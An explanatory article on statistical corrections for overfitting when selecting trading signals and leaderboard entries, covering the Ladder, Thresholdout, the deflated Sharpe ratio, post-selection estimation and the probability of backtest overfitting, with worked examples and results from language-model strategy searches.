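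Holdout scores can also be inflated without any intention to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 random candidate predictors. The analyst kept predictors whose correlation with the answer had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest. The combination scored over 63% on the holdout, although its true accuracy was 50%. This happened even though the analyst had confirmed every predictor on the holdout, which looks like careful practice.

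Repeated testing does damage when contributors choose each submission based on earlier scores. The largest scoring error on n hidden examples grows only like √(log k / n) if contributors fix all k submissions in advance, but it can grow like √(k / n) if they adapt to the scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the usual guarantee becomes worthless once the number of submissions reaches the number of examples.

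### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it clearly beats the contributor's previous best. The aggregator chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and then follows the same procedure for each submission:

1. Calculate the submission's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If this is lower than the last reported error by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and report it.
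3. Otherwise, report the previous figure again.

| Submission | Actual error on hidden data | Error needed for a new report | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | any | 47% |
| 2 | 46.6% | below 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 48.1% | below 46% | 47% |
| 4 | 45.2% | below 46% | 45% |
| 5 | 44.4% | below 44% | 45% |

The contributor cannot tell that the second submission was slightly better than the first or that the third was worse, so they cannot exploit small differences. The error rate cannot fall below zero, so there can be only about 100 new reports. Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the reported best score grows at most like (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so a contributor gains little from submitting many more times.

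They also give a version that automatically sets the step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. This version withstood their majority-vote attack, while the method that the machine-learning competition site Kaggle was using gave badly inflated scores. They then reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as the originals, so honest entrants would have lost little.

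The simplest form of the Ladder keeps a separate record for each contributor, which makes it vulnerable to Sybil accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data this form needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Blum and Hardt instead keep one record for each rank on the leaderboard, so their method does not depend on who owns which account.

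Trading signals are a harder case because there is so little data. Three years of monthly returns provide only 36 observations, and with so few, the Ladder's guarantee is too loose to be useful. If two signals have unrelated returns, the standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios over three years is about 0.8. A contributor would have to improve by that much to see a new score. Counting each stock separately gives many more observations, but stocks tend to move together, so these observations contain much less independent information than their number suggests.

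### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only a contributor's best result. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, which can check any result a contributor finds on the training data. It compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the contributor learns only that the result held up. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

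With a threshold of four percentage points, a contributor whose signal is right 56% of the time in training and 55% in the holdout would see 56% again. If the holdout figure were 50%, the contributor would see a figure close to 50%, and the budget would fall by one. The method also adds noise to the threshold, so contributors cannot work out the exact holdout score by testing signals near the boundary.

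The approach comes from differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a dataset without revealing much about any one example in it. If the answers hardly depend on any single example, a contributor cannot use them to fit those examples. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of them involve overfitting.

In the random-data simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When the researchers added 20 predictors that worked, the analyst could still find a good model. Both simulations support the method, but they used less noise than the proof requires, so its formal guarantee doesn't cover them. As with the Ladder, an aggregator with only a few years of returns has too little data for a strong guarantee and would do better to use its holdout only once.

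### Why some public leaderboards hold up

Blum and Hardt mention many complaints on Kaggle's forums about overfitting to the public leaderboard. But *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) recounts that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public rankings with final rankings on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues tested image-recognition models on new pictures after years of competition on the ImageNet benchmark. The models' ranking was remarkably consistent with the old one, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025).

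*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. It found that some companies tested many variants privately and disclosed only the best results. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the variants' true level, even if every vote was genuine.

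Both findings can be right because they concern different situations. Kaggle determines the final ranking on separate data, so a lucky public score does not by itself improve a competitor's final rank. A company that chooses a variant by its score and then publishes the same score has not checked that result on separate data.

Kaggle's public scores stayed close to the final ones for several possible reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that entrants who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. In the competition they studied, the top entries also tended to fail on the same examples, which reduces the differences in score that arise by chance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers.

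Kaggle's record is less reassuring for trading signals, where luck matters much more relative to skill. With 4,000 test questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, and the best of 100 equally good, independent entries would score about two points above its true accuracy. Over one year of returns, the best of 100 unskilled signals would show a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5. An aggregator that lets contributors test variants privately should therefore count every variant as a trial, or score the chosen one only on outcomes after the choice.

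## The deflated Sharpe ratio as a test of one track record

An aggregator that knows how many trials went into a backtest still has to decide how much to discount the result. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) proposes a test for a single selected track record. The test compares the record's Sharpe ratio with the highest ratio expected from the same number of unskilled trials, and it adjusts for non-normal returns.

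The test's formulas use per-period Sharpe ratios, so a record of daily returns needs daily ratios. A daily ratio is the annual ratio divided by the square root of the number of trading days in a year, which is about 15.8 for 250 days.

### Sampling error when large losses are rare

The rule of thumb that an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√years assumes normal returns. Many trading strategies instead have negative skewness, meaning that their extreme losses outweigh their extreme gains, and high kurtosis, meaning that extreme days are more common than in a normal distribution. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes, for example, earns a little in most months and occasionally loses a lot. If few of those losses fall within the record, the average return looks too high and the standard deviation too low, and both errors raise the Sharpe ratio. The standard error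 therefore becomes

SE = √[(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) / (T − 1)]

where SR is the measured ratio per period, T is the number of returns, and skew and kurt are the skewness and kurtosis of those returns. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

Bailey and Lopez de Prado consider a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years, or 1,250 daily returns, with a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The daily ratio is 2.5/15.8, or 0.158, and the bracket in the formula is 1 + 0.474 + 0.056 = 1.53. The standard error of the daily ratio is 0.035, or 0.55 annualized, compared with 0.45 if the returns were normal. Nearly all of the increase comes from the skewness.

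The correction reflects only losses that have already happened. After five calm years, the returns of a crash insurance seller would show little skewness, so the estimated standard error of its Sharpe ratio would be far too small.

### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) measures how clearly a record beats some benchmark ratio, SR*:

PSR(SR*) = Φ[(SR − SR*) / SE]

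Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a number of standard errors into a probability. SR*, like SR, is expressed per period. In the example, the measured ratio is 4.5 standard errors above zero, so the PSR against a benchmark of zero is above 0.9999.

That would be convincing only if no one had tried any other strategies, because the PSR doesn't adjust for selection. The best of the 8,800 trading rules passed this same test on random prices.

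### Raising the benchmark to match the search

Suppose that a developer tests N strategies with no skill and keeps the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. The measured ratios scatter around zero. Bailey and colleagues approximate the average height of the best one, in standard deviations of that scatter, as

M(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. The formula assumes independent trials and a large N. It gives 1.57 for 10 trials, 2.53 for 100 and 3.26 for 1,000. Multiplying by the standard deviation of the trials' ratios gives the threshold, and the deflated Sharpe ratio is the PSR measured against it:

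SR₀ = √V × M(N)

DSR = PSR(SR₀)

V is the variance of the per-period Sharpe ratios across all the trials. In the example, the developer ran 100 trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5. The daily variance is 0.5/250, or 0.002. The threshold is the square root of that, 0.0447, times 2.53, which gives 0.1132 per day, or 1.79 per year. The strategy's daily Sharpe ratio of 0.158 is 1.28 standard errors above the threshold, so the DSR is 0.90.

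The customary pass mark for the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) is 0.95, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years fails. Its DSR would have been 0.94 if its returns had been normally distributed.

The result, 0.90, is the chance that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of exactly 1.79 would have scored below 2.5. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post that works through the example in code, wrongly concludes that the strategy has a 90% chance of a positive Sharpe ratio. The test compares the strategy with 1.79, not zero, and turning the result into a probability about this particular strategy requires a prior.

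Units are another trap. Anyone who enters the annual ratios of 2.5 and 1.79 alongside T = 1,250 will get a DSR of 1.00.

### How the verdict depends on the number of trials

If everything else in the example stays the same, the number of trials alone can turn near-certainty into a clear failure.

| Trials | Annual threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| 46 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
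| 100 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 2.73 | 0.34 |

The formula for M(N) does not apply at N = 1, where the threshold is zero. A developer who commits to a single strategy before looking at the data therefore faces no deflation.

The strategy passes only if it was the best of 46 or fewer trials. An aggregator that does not know how many trials the developer ran can calculate this break-even count and judge whether the developer probably stayed within it. The developer who ran 60 momentum trials before submitting anything would already have exceeded it.

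The threshold and the DSR also depend on the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials. Over five years, luck alone would give the annual ratios of unskilled strategies a variance of about 1/5, or 0.2. The example's variance of 0.5 is larger, which suggests that the trials differed in true quality as well as in luck. With a variance of 0.2, the threshold would have been 1.13 and the DSR 0.99.

### The minimum backtest length

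Bailey and colleagues also used M(N) to work out how much data a search of a given size needs. If unskilled trials differ only by luck, the best of N will show an annual ratio of about M(N)/√years. Setting this equal to a target ratio and solving for the number of years gives

minimum backtest length = (M(N) / target)² years

which is always less than 2 ln(N) / target². The target here is an annual ratio. For a target of 1, seven trials need two years of data, 45 need five years, 100 need 6.4 and 1,000 need 10.6. A strategy with only seven on/off settings has 128 versions, enough to need almost seven years.

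With five years of data, then, a developer should try no more than 45 independent configurations, the number at which the best ratio among unskilled strategies averages 1. The chance that at least one of 45 unskilled strategies reaches 1 is about 44%, and it takes about 180 trials to raise that chance to 90%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find an unskilled strategy with a ratio of 1.

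But 44% is hardly reassuring, and Bailey and colleagues call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient. A strategy that only just reaches the target after the minimum number of years has a DSR of 0.50.

### Whose trials to count

The count should include every trial that used the same data and could have become the selected result. Suppose 1,000 contributors each test 50 unskilled strategies on the same five years of prices and submit their best. The aggregator then picks the best submission, whose backtest shows a Sharpe ratio of 1.9. If the trials are independent and differ only by luck, the DSR depends heavily on which trials the aggregator counts.

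| Trials counted | N | Annual threshold | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winning submission | 1 | 0 | above 0.99 |
| The winner's private search | 50 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| All submissions | 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.84 |
| All private searches | 50,000 | 1.90 | 0.50 |

Only the last row is right, because any of the 50,000 trials could have won. A contributor who disclosed all 50 of its trials would still pass if the aggregator did not account for its own selection among contributors.

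Hidden trials also distort the variance. The 1,000 submissions are all winners of private searches, so their ratios cluster around 1.0 with a standard deviation of only about 0.2, instead of the 0.45 that luck produces among all trials. An aggregator that calculated V from the submissions would get a threshold of about 0.7 and a DSR above 0.99. However, the average ratio of about 1.0 reveals the search, because 1,000 unskilled strategies submitted without selection would average about zero.

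If the aggregator instead chooses contributors by their live records, it needs to count only the 1,000 it chose among, not their private searches.

Counting trials that could not have produced the result is also a mistake. Gencay included a portfolio that held all the stocks in equal amounts. Its five-year record scored 0.99 as a benchmark chosen in advance, but 0.45 when deflated by the 102 trials of an AI agent's search, although no search had produced the portfolio.

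Some relevant trials happened long before the contributor started work. Even if a contributor tests a well-known pattern only once, other people spent decades selecting it from the hundreds of variables that Harvey and Liu counted, and no private record includes those earlier trials.

### What a trial ledger changes

In Gencay's system, agents can test a strategy only through one function, which records each test in the trial ledger. Each entry needs at least the strategy's settings, the data period and the resulting returns. The aggregator can use these to calculate N and V and to examine how similar the trials were.

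Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, kept such a ledger while testing whether AI models that read company news could predict stock returns. They could add entries but not remove them, and the number of entries set the DSR threshold. They also fixed their hypotheses and code before opening the test period, which they opened only once. Some trading conditions they selected on earlier data had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on that data but failed in the test period.

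Without a ledger of trials, an evaluator has to guess at inputs such as V. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, takes V from seven versions of a selling rule because those were the only trials that could be rerun. The documented trials had also varied the buying rule and a limit on positions, so the true variance could be quite different. *QuantCortex* (2026), which audits financial backtests, is more cautious when the trial history is incomplete, reporting ordinary performance figures and describing them as conditional on the strategies in the study.

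A ledger records only the trials run in the software that writes it. A developer could search on another computer and then enter the winner as a single trial. A dishonest contributor could also lower the threshold by padding the ledger with trials that have nearly identical Sharpe ratios. An aggregator that cannot control where the search runs should therefore rely on live records.

### A search with a hundred candidates

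Gencay's search, published in August 2026, is an example of the DSR applied with a full ledger. The language model, GPT-4.1, proposed 100 complete strategies, guided by a rotating list of 20 hints such as momentum, reversal and low volatility. The system tested them, with trading costs deducted, on the 200 most heavily traded stocks and held back the last four years of data.

Ninety-nine of the proposals were valid, and some reference strategies brought the ledger to 102 trials. The best proposal traded against recent price moves, using a momentum indicator and unusual trading volume, and updated its positions monthly. During the search, the best Sharpe ratio so far rose from −0.07 to 1.69, while the threshold rose to 1.21. The final DSR was 0.86, below the pass mark.

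In the held-out years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18 and it returned 4.7%, while holding all the stocks in equal amounts returned 40.8%. This fits the DSR's warning, but it is a single outcome, and the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14.

Gencay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, which tried 39 distinct combinations of inputs, compared with 22 for GPT-4.1, but only 80 of its 100 proposals were valid. Its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 and a DSR of 0.18, and then lost 29% in the held-out years. Both models are well behind the strongest ones of December 2026, so the searches provide little evidence of what current models could find. A stronger model's strategies would still have to clear a threshold that rises with the number of candidates searched. With the same variance across trials, the threshold for a search of 10,000 candidates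 is about 1.5 times as high as for a search of 100.

Gencay also tested a gold-trading system of his own as a single hypothesis, with no deflation. It scored 0.85 on data from 2007–2016, which Gencay calls the system's development decade, and then lost 13% over nine years in which gold gained 257%. Counting the system as one hypothesis would leave out any versions tried and dropped while building it.

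### Other corrections for a single winner

For published strategies with decades of data, Harvey and Liu's haircut, described earlier, cuts a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 to 0.21 after 50 tests, but cuts one of 0.78 only to 0.72.

This method is more lenient than the DSR. In its simplest form, which assumes independent trials and normal returns, it reduces the Sharpe ratio of 2.5 in Bailey and Lopez de Prado's example to about 2.1, which is still highly significant. For Gencay's best strategy, it gives a 1.6% chance that luck alone would produce so high a ratio, so the strategy would pass at the usual 5% level, with its ratio reduced to about 1.1. The confidence interval around the strategy's later ratio of 0.18 just includes 1.1, so the later result doesn't confirm the DSR's stricter verdict.

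White's reality check, published in 2000, uses the complete return history of every trial. The evaluator first subtracts each strategy's average advantage over a benchmark, so that none has any skill. The evaluator then draws dates at random, using the same dates for every strategy, and records the best result. Thousands of repetitions show how often luck alone produces a result as good as the real winner's. Using the same dates preserves the correlations between strategies, so a hundred near-copies raise the threshold hardly more than one strategy would. With the DSR, the evaluator has to adjust N for such copies separately.

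According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), Hansen later made White's test better at detecting real skill, and Romano and Wolf extended it to identify every strategy that beats the benchmark, not only the best. The paper also warns that different backtesting software can give different Sharpe ratios for the same strategy, a problem that none of these corrections addresses.

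Pav (2026), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, points out that many such tests can establish that some strategy in a set is good without establishing that the selected one is. His alternative accounts for the selection by comparing the winner with the runner-up. Suppose the best of several independent trials has a five-year Sharpe ratio of 2.5. The p-value for the winner having no skill is about 0.00003 if the runner-up has a ratio of 1.5, but 0.28 if the runner-up has 2.4, because selection among similar strategies would produce a narrow win. The test is therefore good at confirming one outstanding strategy but weak when many are about equally good.

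### Estimating the winner's true ratio

An aggregator often needs an estimate more than a verdict. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared several ways of estimating the true ratio of a search's winner. Subtracting the expected luck, M(N)/√years, from the measured ratio is an obvious choice, but he does not recommend it. The James–Stein estimator did best overall. It pulls the winner towards the average of all trials:

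estimate = mean + s × (best − mean)

s = 1 − (N − 2) / (years × S)

The ratios are annual, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each trial's ratio and the mean. If s is negative, we set it to zero. When the trials differ no more than they would by luck, s is close to zero and the estimate is close to the average ratio. When they differ much more, the estimate preserves most of the best trial's lead over the average.

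If the average trial in Bailey and Lopez de Prado's example had a ratio of zero, s would be 0.60 and the estimate about 1.5. Gencay's threshold implies that the annual ratios in the GPT-4.1 search had a standard deviation of about 0.48, barely above the 0.45 expected from luck. The estimate for the winner is about 0.2, again assuming an average of zero.

| Correction | Example with a ratio of 2.5 | GPT-4.1 search with a ratio of 1.69 | What it needs from the search |
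|---|---|---|---|
| DSR | 0.90, fails | 0.86, fails | Number of trials and variance of their ratios |
| Harvey and Liu's haircut | 2.1, passes | 1.1, passes | Number of trials |
| James–Stein | About 1.5 | About 0.2 | Number of trials, and mean and variance of their ratios |
| White's reality check | Cannot be calculated from these figures | Cannot be calculated from these figures | Every trial's return history |

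The James–Stein estimate is close to the 0.18 that Gencay's strategy later achieved, but this may be partly chance. The formula assumes that luck is independent across trials, but many of the trials were variations on the same ideas and so shared some of it. The estimator can also shrink the estimate for a single outstanding strategy too far. Pav prefers a more complicated method when only a few strategies in a large set are likely to be good.

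His simulations also covered a problem every aggregator has: comparing winners from searches of different sizes. One contributor may have backtested hundreds of ideas and another a few versions of one idea. Across 60,000 simulated searches, the rank correlation between the winners' measured and true ratios was only 0.21. Subtracting the expected luck raised it to 0.62, and James–Stein raised it to 0.76.

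The order reversed when the trials were strongly correlated. The uncorrected ratio did best at 0.46, compared with 0.32 for James–Stein. If all the trials rise and fall together, luck hardly affects which one ranks first. Pav cautions that the simulated settings may not be typical of real searches.

### Is the test too strict?

The DSR is stricter than its 0.95 threshold suggests. If 100 independent trials are all unskilled, the chance that the best one passes is about 0.15%, not 5%. To pass, its Sharpe ratio must be about 4.17 standard errors above zero, which is 2.53 to match the best result expected from luck and another 1.64 to reach 0.95. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of trials, would require only about 3.3 standard errors at the 5% level.

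The extra strictness comes from the benchmark. Passing the DSR is evidence that the true Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold, which is much harder to show than that it exceeds zero. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 has real skill, but it should fail if the threshold is 1.79.

This makes the test poor at detecting moderate skill. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list ignoring a test's power, its chance of detecting skill that exists, as a common error. The table shows approximately how long a record a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs to reach a DSR of 0.95, if returns are normally distributed and the other trials differ only by luck.

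| Trials | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 100 | 17 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 33 |

When a track record is short, the threshold can be almost impossible to reach. Dehkordi and colleagues counted 545 trials and had a test period of 139 days, which gave a threshold of 0.26 for the daily Sharpe ratio, or about 4 annualized. They used the test period only once, so if most of the trials used only the earlier data, counting all of them made the threshold stricter than necessary.

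The DSR's assumptions can make the test too strict or too lenient. Correlated trials provide fewer chances to get lucky than the same number of independent trials, so counting each one in full makes the threshold too high. Real differences in quality between trials also raise V, and therefore the threshold, even though they are not luck. On the other hand, the formula assumes that each period's return is independent of the last. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a different standard error for markets in which calm and turbulent periods persist.

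One case in Gencay's results seems to support the objection. Five further GPT-4.1 searches, of 18 trials each, arrived at similar strategies that traded after bursts of volatility. All five made money in the held-out years, with Sharpe ratios from 0.59 to 0.70, yet their DSRs were only 0.15 to 0.29. But over the same years, holding the stocks in equal amounts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60, and an index fund had 0.67. An aggregator that rejected all five strategies would have missed little, because it could have held the index fund instead.

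Whether the DSR is too strict depends on the decision. A firm about to put most of its capital into one strategy has good reason to require 0.95. An aggregator that combines hundreds of signals can tolerate some useless ones at small weights, and excluding every contributor below 0.95 would discard much of the moderate skill in the pool. A shrunken estimate is more useful to the aggregator than a fixed threshold because it lets the aggregator give a promising but unproven contributor a small weight instead of none.

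## The probability of backtest overfitting as a test of the selection rule

The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) tests one winning record. An aggregator that repeatedly selects contributors also needs to know whether picking the top scorer from its pool works. It can use the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), which is the estimated chance that the contributor who ranks first on the data used for selection will rank below the median on other data.

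*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines a selection process as overfit if its winners are expected to rank below the median out of sample. An aggregator using such a process could expect to get better-ranked contributors by choosing at random.

### How the calculation works

Bailey and colleagues estimate PBO by combinatorially symmetric cross-validation (CSCV), which repeatedly picks a winner on half of the data and checks its rank on the other half:

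1. Put the returns in a table with one row per period and one column per contributor. Every column must cover the same periods.
2. Cut the table into an even number of blocks, S, each a run of consecutive rows of the same length.
3. Take half of the blocks as the in-sample half. The remaining blocks are the out-of-sample half.
4. Score every contributor on the in-sample half and note the winner.
5. Score every contributor on the out-of-sample half and find the winner's rank r there, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The relative rank is ω = r / (N + 1).
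6. Calculate the logit of that rank, λ = ln[ω / (1 − ω)], which is negative below the median, zero at the median and positive above it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every possible choice of half the blocks. PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less.

The score can be the Sharpe ratio or any other measure the aggregator can compute on part of a record. Contributors do not have to reveal how their signals work, because the method uses only returns.

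### Five contributors and four quarters

Suppose five contributors earned the following returns, in percent. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is the sum of the returns instead of the Sharpe ratio.

| Contributor | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | −4 | −1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| E | −4 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 5 |

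With each quarter as a block, there are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. If the first two quarters are in-sample, A has the best result, at 11%. In the last two quarters A loses 5%, the worst result of the five, so its rank is 1. Its relative rank is therefore 1/6, and the logit is ln(0.2), or −1.61.

| In-sample quarters | Winner | In-sample return | Out-of-sample return | Out-of-sample rank | Logit |
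|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 11 | −5 | 1 | −1.61 |
| 1 and 3 | B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 4 | B | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | E | 8 | −3 | 1 | −1.61 |
| 2 and 4 | C | 8 | 2 | 2 | −0.69 |
| 3 and 4 | E | 9 | −4 | 1 | −1.61 |

Five of the six logits are zero or less, so PBO is 0.83. One of the five is exactly zero, and counting only the negative logits would lower PBO to 0.67, which shows how coarse the measure is in a small pool.

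The winners averaged 8.3% in the halves used to select them and 0% in the other halves. A contributor drawn at random would have averaged 3.2% over two quarters, so in this pool, picking the winner on half a year of returns was worse than picking at random.

B did best over the full year, so the aggregator would presumably choose it. But the 0.83 is not the probability that B has no skill. B won two of the splits and performed well out of sample in both. The failures came from the splits that A, C and E won.

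An aggregator that selects 50 contributors at a time can use the same splits and apply its own selection rule in step 4. It should then compare the selected group with random groups of 50, because almost any blend of 50 signals will have a higher Sharpe ratio than the median single contributor.

### Why 12,870 splits are not 12,870 observations

Bailey and colleagues consider 16 blocks reasonable in most cases, which gives 12,870 splits. The standard error they calculate for the estimate, below 0.0045, would be correct if the splits were independent, but they all rearrange the same 16 blocks. Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019), in *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, object that this overlap makes the out-of-sample results highly correlated, which distorts standard errors and hypothesis tests.

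The problem is easiest to see with two equally skilled contributors whose returns are independent. PBO is then the share of splits in which the leader in one half trails in the other. It averages 0.5 across many datasets, but in any one dataset the estimate is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A contributor that happens to have a large lead over the whole period will lead in both halves of most splits, so PBO will be low. With more contributors, the estimates cluster more tightly around 0.5, but much less tightly than 0.0045 implies.

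Bailey and colleagues checked the method's accuracy by comparing its estimates with a theoretical calculation for many combinations of skill, record length and pool size. The average difference was 2.1 percentage points. The largest was 9.9 points, where the method gave 24.7% instead of 14.8%. But each of their figures is the mean of estimates from 1,000 simulated datasets, so the comparison shows that the method is roughly right on average. It doesn't show how accurate a single estimate is, and an aggregator has only one dataset.

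"The Probability of Backtest Overfitting" suggests the customary cutoff, rejecting a selection process if its PBO is above 0.05. For the two equally skilled contributors, this works like an ordinary significance test, since about 5% of datasets would pass by luck.

### The original test cases

Bailey and colleagues simulated 100 strategies, giving 99 of them a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over 1,000 days and varying the ratio of the last one. They then doubled the number of strategies or days.

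| Ratio of the last strategy | 100 strategies, 1,000 days | 200 strategies, 1,000 days | 100 strategies, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | close to 1 | close to 1 | close to 1 |
| 1 | 0.7–0.8 | 0.75–0.85 | 0.4–0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2–0.3 | 0–0.04 |

PBO rises as the pool grows and falls as the record lengthens, as it should. A larger pool gives more unskilled strategies a chance to outscore the good one, and a longer record makes this less likely.

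The first row is misleading, however. If nobody has any skill, the winner is equally likely to land in the upper or lower half of the later ranking, so PBO should average 0.5. The simulation produced 1 because the researchers adjusted every record to a ratio of exactly zero over the whole period, so a strategy that did well in one half had to do badly in the other. In real unskilled records, the two halves do not offset each other exactly. A PBO far above 0.5 may mean that the contributors' full-period results are unusually close together, as in the simulation, or that whatever worked in some blocks failed in others.

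A more realistic test used the 8,800 monthly trading rules from the same four authors' *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*. On random prices, the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 and PBO was 0.55. They then created a real pattern by raising returns on the first five trading days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, which would hardly have distinguished the real pattern from chance, but PBO fell to 0.13.

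### Performance degradation and probability of loss

The same splits provide two other measures. Performance degradation is the relationship between the winner's score in the half used to select it and its score in the other half. The probability of loss is the share of splits in which the winner loses money out of sample. In the worked example, this is three out of six.

In one of Bailey and colleagues' examples, every in-sample winner had a Sharpe ratio between 1 and 3, but about 78% of the out-of-sample ratios were negative, and PBO was 0.74. For a real investment strategy, only 3% were negative. With the 8,800 rules, 53% of the out-of-sample ratios were negative on random prices and 13% were negative with the planted pattern.

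Bailey and colleagues also fit a line through the pairs of scores and expect it to slope downward in most practical cases. They argue that a model fitted too closely to the past becomes unfit for the future. But much of the slope arises because a contributor's returns in the two halves add up to a fixed total. E earned 5% over the year, so when it earned 9% in one half it had to lose 4% in the other, and when it earned 8% it had to lose 3%. The same would be true of a highly skilled contributor, so a downward slope is weak evidence of overfitting, though the level of the out-of-sample scores is still informative.

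### PBO in Gencay's experiments

Gencay calculated PBO with 16 blocks for several sets of trading strategies, using only the design period, the years available to the search. A small grid of nine trials on standard stock factors, such as momentum and low volatility, had a PBO of 0.83. The median logit was −1.39, which corresponds to ranking second-worst of the nine. None of the factors made money in the design period or did well afterwards, so distrusting the ranking did little harm.

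The table shows four searches by language models.

| Search | Trials | PBO | Best strategy's ratio in the design period | Its ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) | 20 | 0.80 | 0.37 | −0.23 |
| Stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | at least 80 | 0.51 | 0.44 | −0.33 |
| Stocks, one proposal with varied settings | 21 | 0.11 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Stocks, GPT-4.1 | 102 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 0.18 |

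Gencay treats the ETF search as a success for PBO, because PBO was high before the strategy failed. The strategy lost 21% over nine years and finished behind a portfolio with random weights. But this is one case, and Gencay concedes that PBO is coarse with about 20 candidates. Gencay says the recorded trials also included reference strategies. Two of these, an index fund and a trend-following rule, had slightly higher design-period ratios than the agent's strategy, at 0.42. If both were among the 20, picking the top scorer would have selected one of them, and both made money afterwards.

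The GPT-4.1 stock search had the lowest PBO, yet its winner's Sharpe ratio collapsed. Gencay explains that most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner kept its rank even though its own advantage disappeared. The search with a PBO of 0.11 is a more extreme case, because its chosen strategy lost money in both periods.

Adding bad contributors to the worked example has the same effect. If five newcomers lose 10% every quarter, the winners and their returns stay the same, but every winner ranks in the top half of the ten contributors, so PBO falls from 0.83 to 0. For this reason, Bailey and colleagues warn against adding trials that are doomed to fail.

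Conversely, PBO will be high in a pool where all the contributors are skilled and about equally good, because the top scorer in one half of the data has no lasting lead over the rest. An aggregator with such a pool should put less effort into ranking contributors and spread its weight more evenly.

PBO helps the aggregator decide whether the differences between scores should influence selection, but it doesn't measure absolute skill. To decide whether the selected contributors are worth having, the aggregator needs to compare their performance with zero or with a cheap alternative such as an index fund.

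### Deciding which records to include

A pool's PBO also depends on trials that its contributors have not disclosed. Suppose 20 contributors have no skill and each submits a single five-year backtest. A newcomer, also unskilled, submits the best of 50,000 private backtests, with a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. This backtest will usually rank first in the in-sample half and high in the other half, so PBO will be low. But the newcomer chose it using all five years, so neither half is out-of-sample for it. To avoid this problem, the table has to use live records or include the private trials.

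The aggregator could also ask for a separate PBO for each contributor's own search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) uses PBO this way, comparing the results of different training settings for a trading agent.

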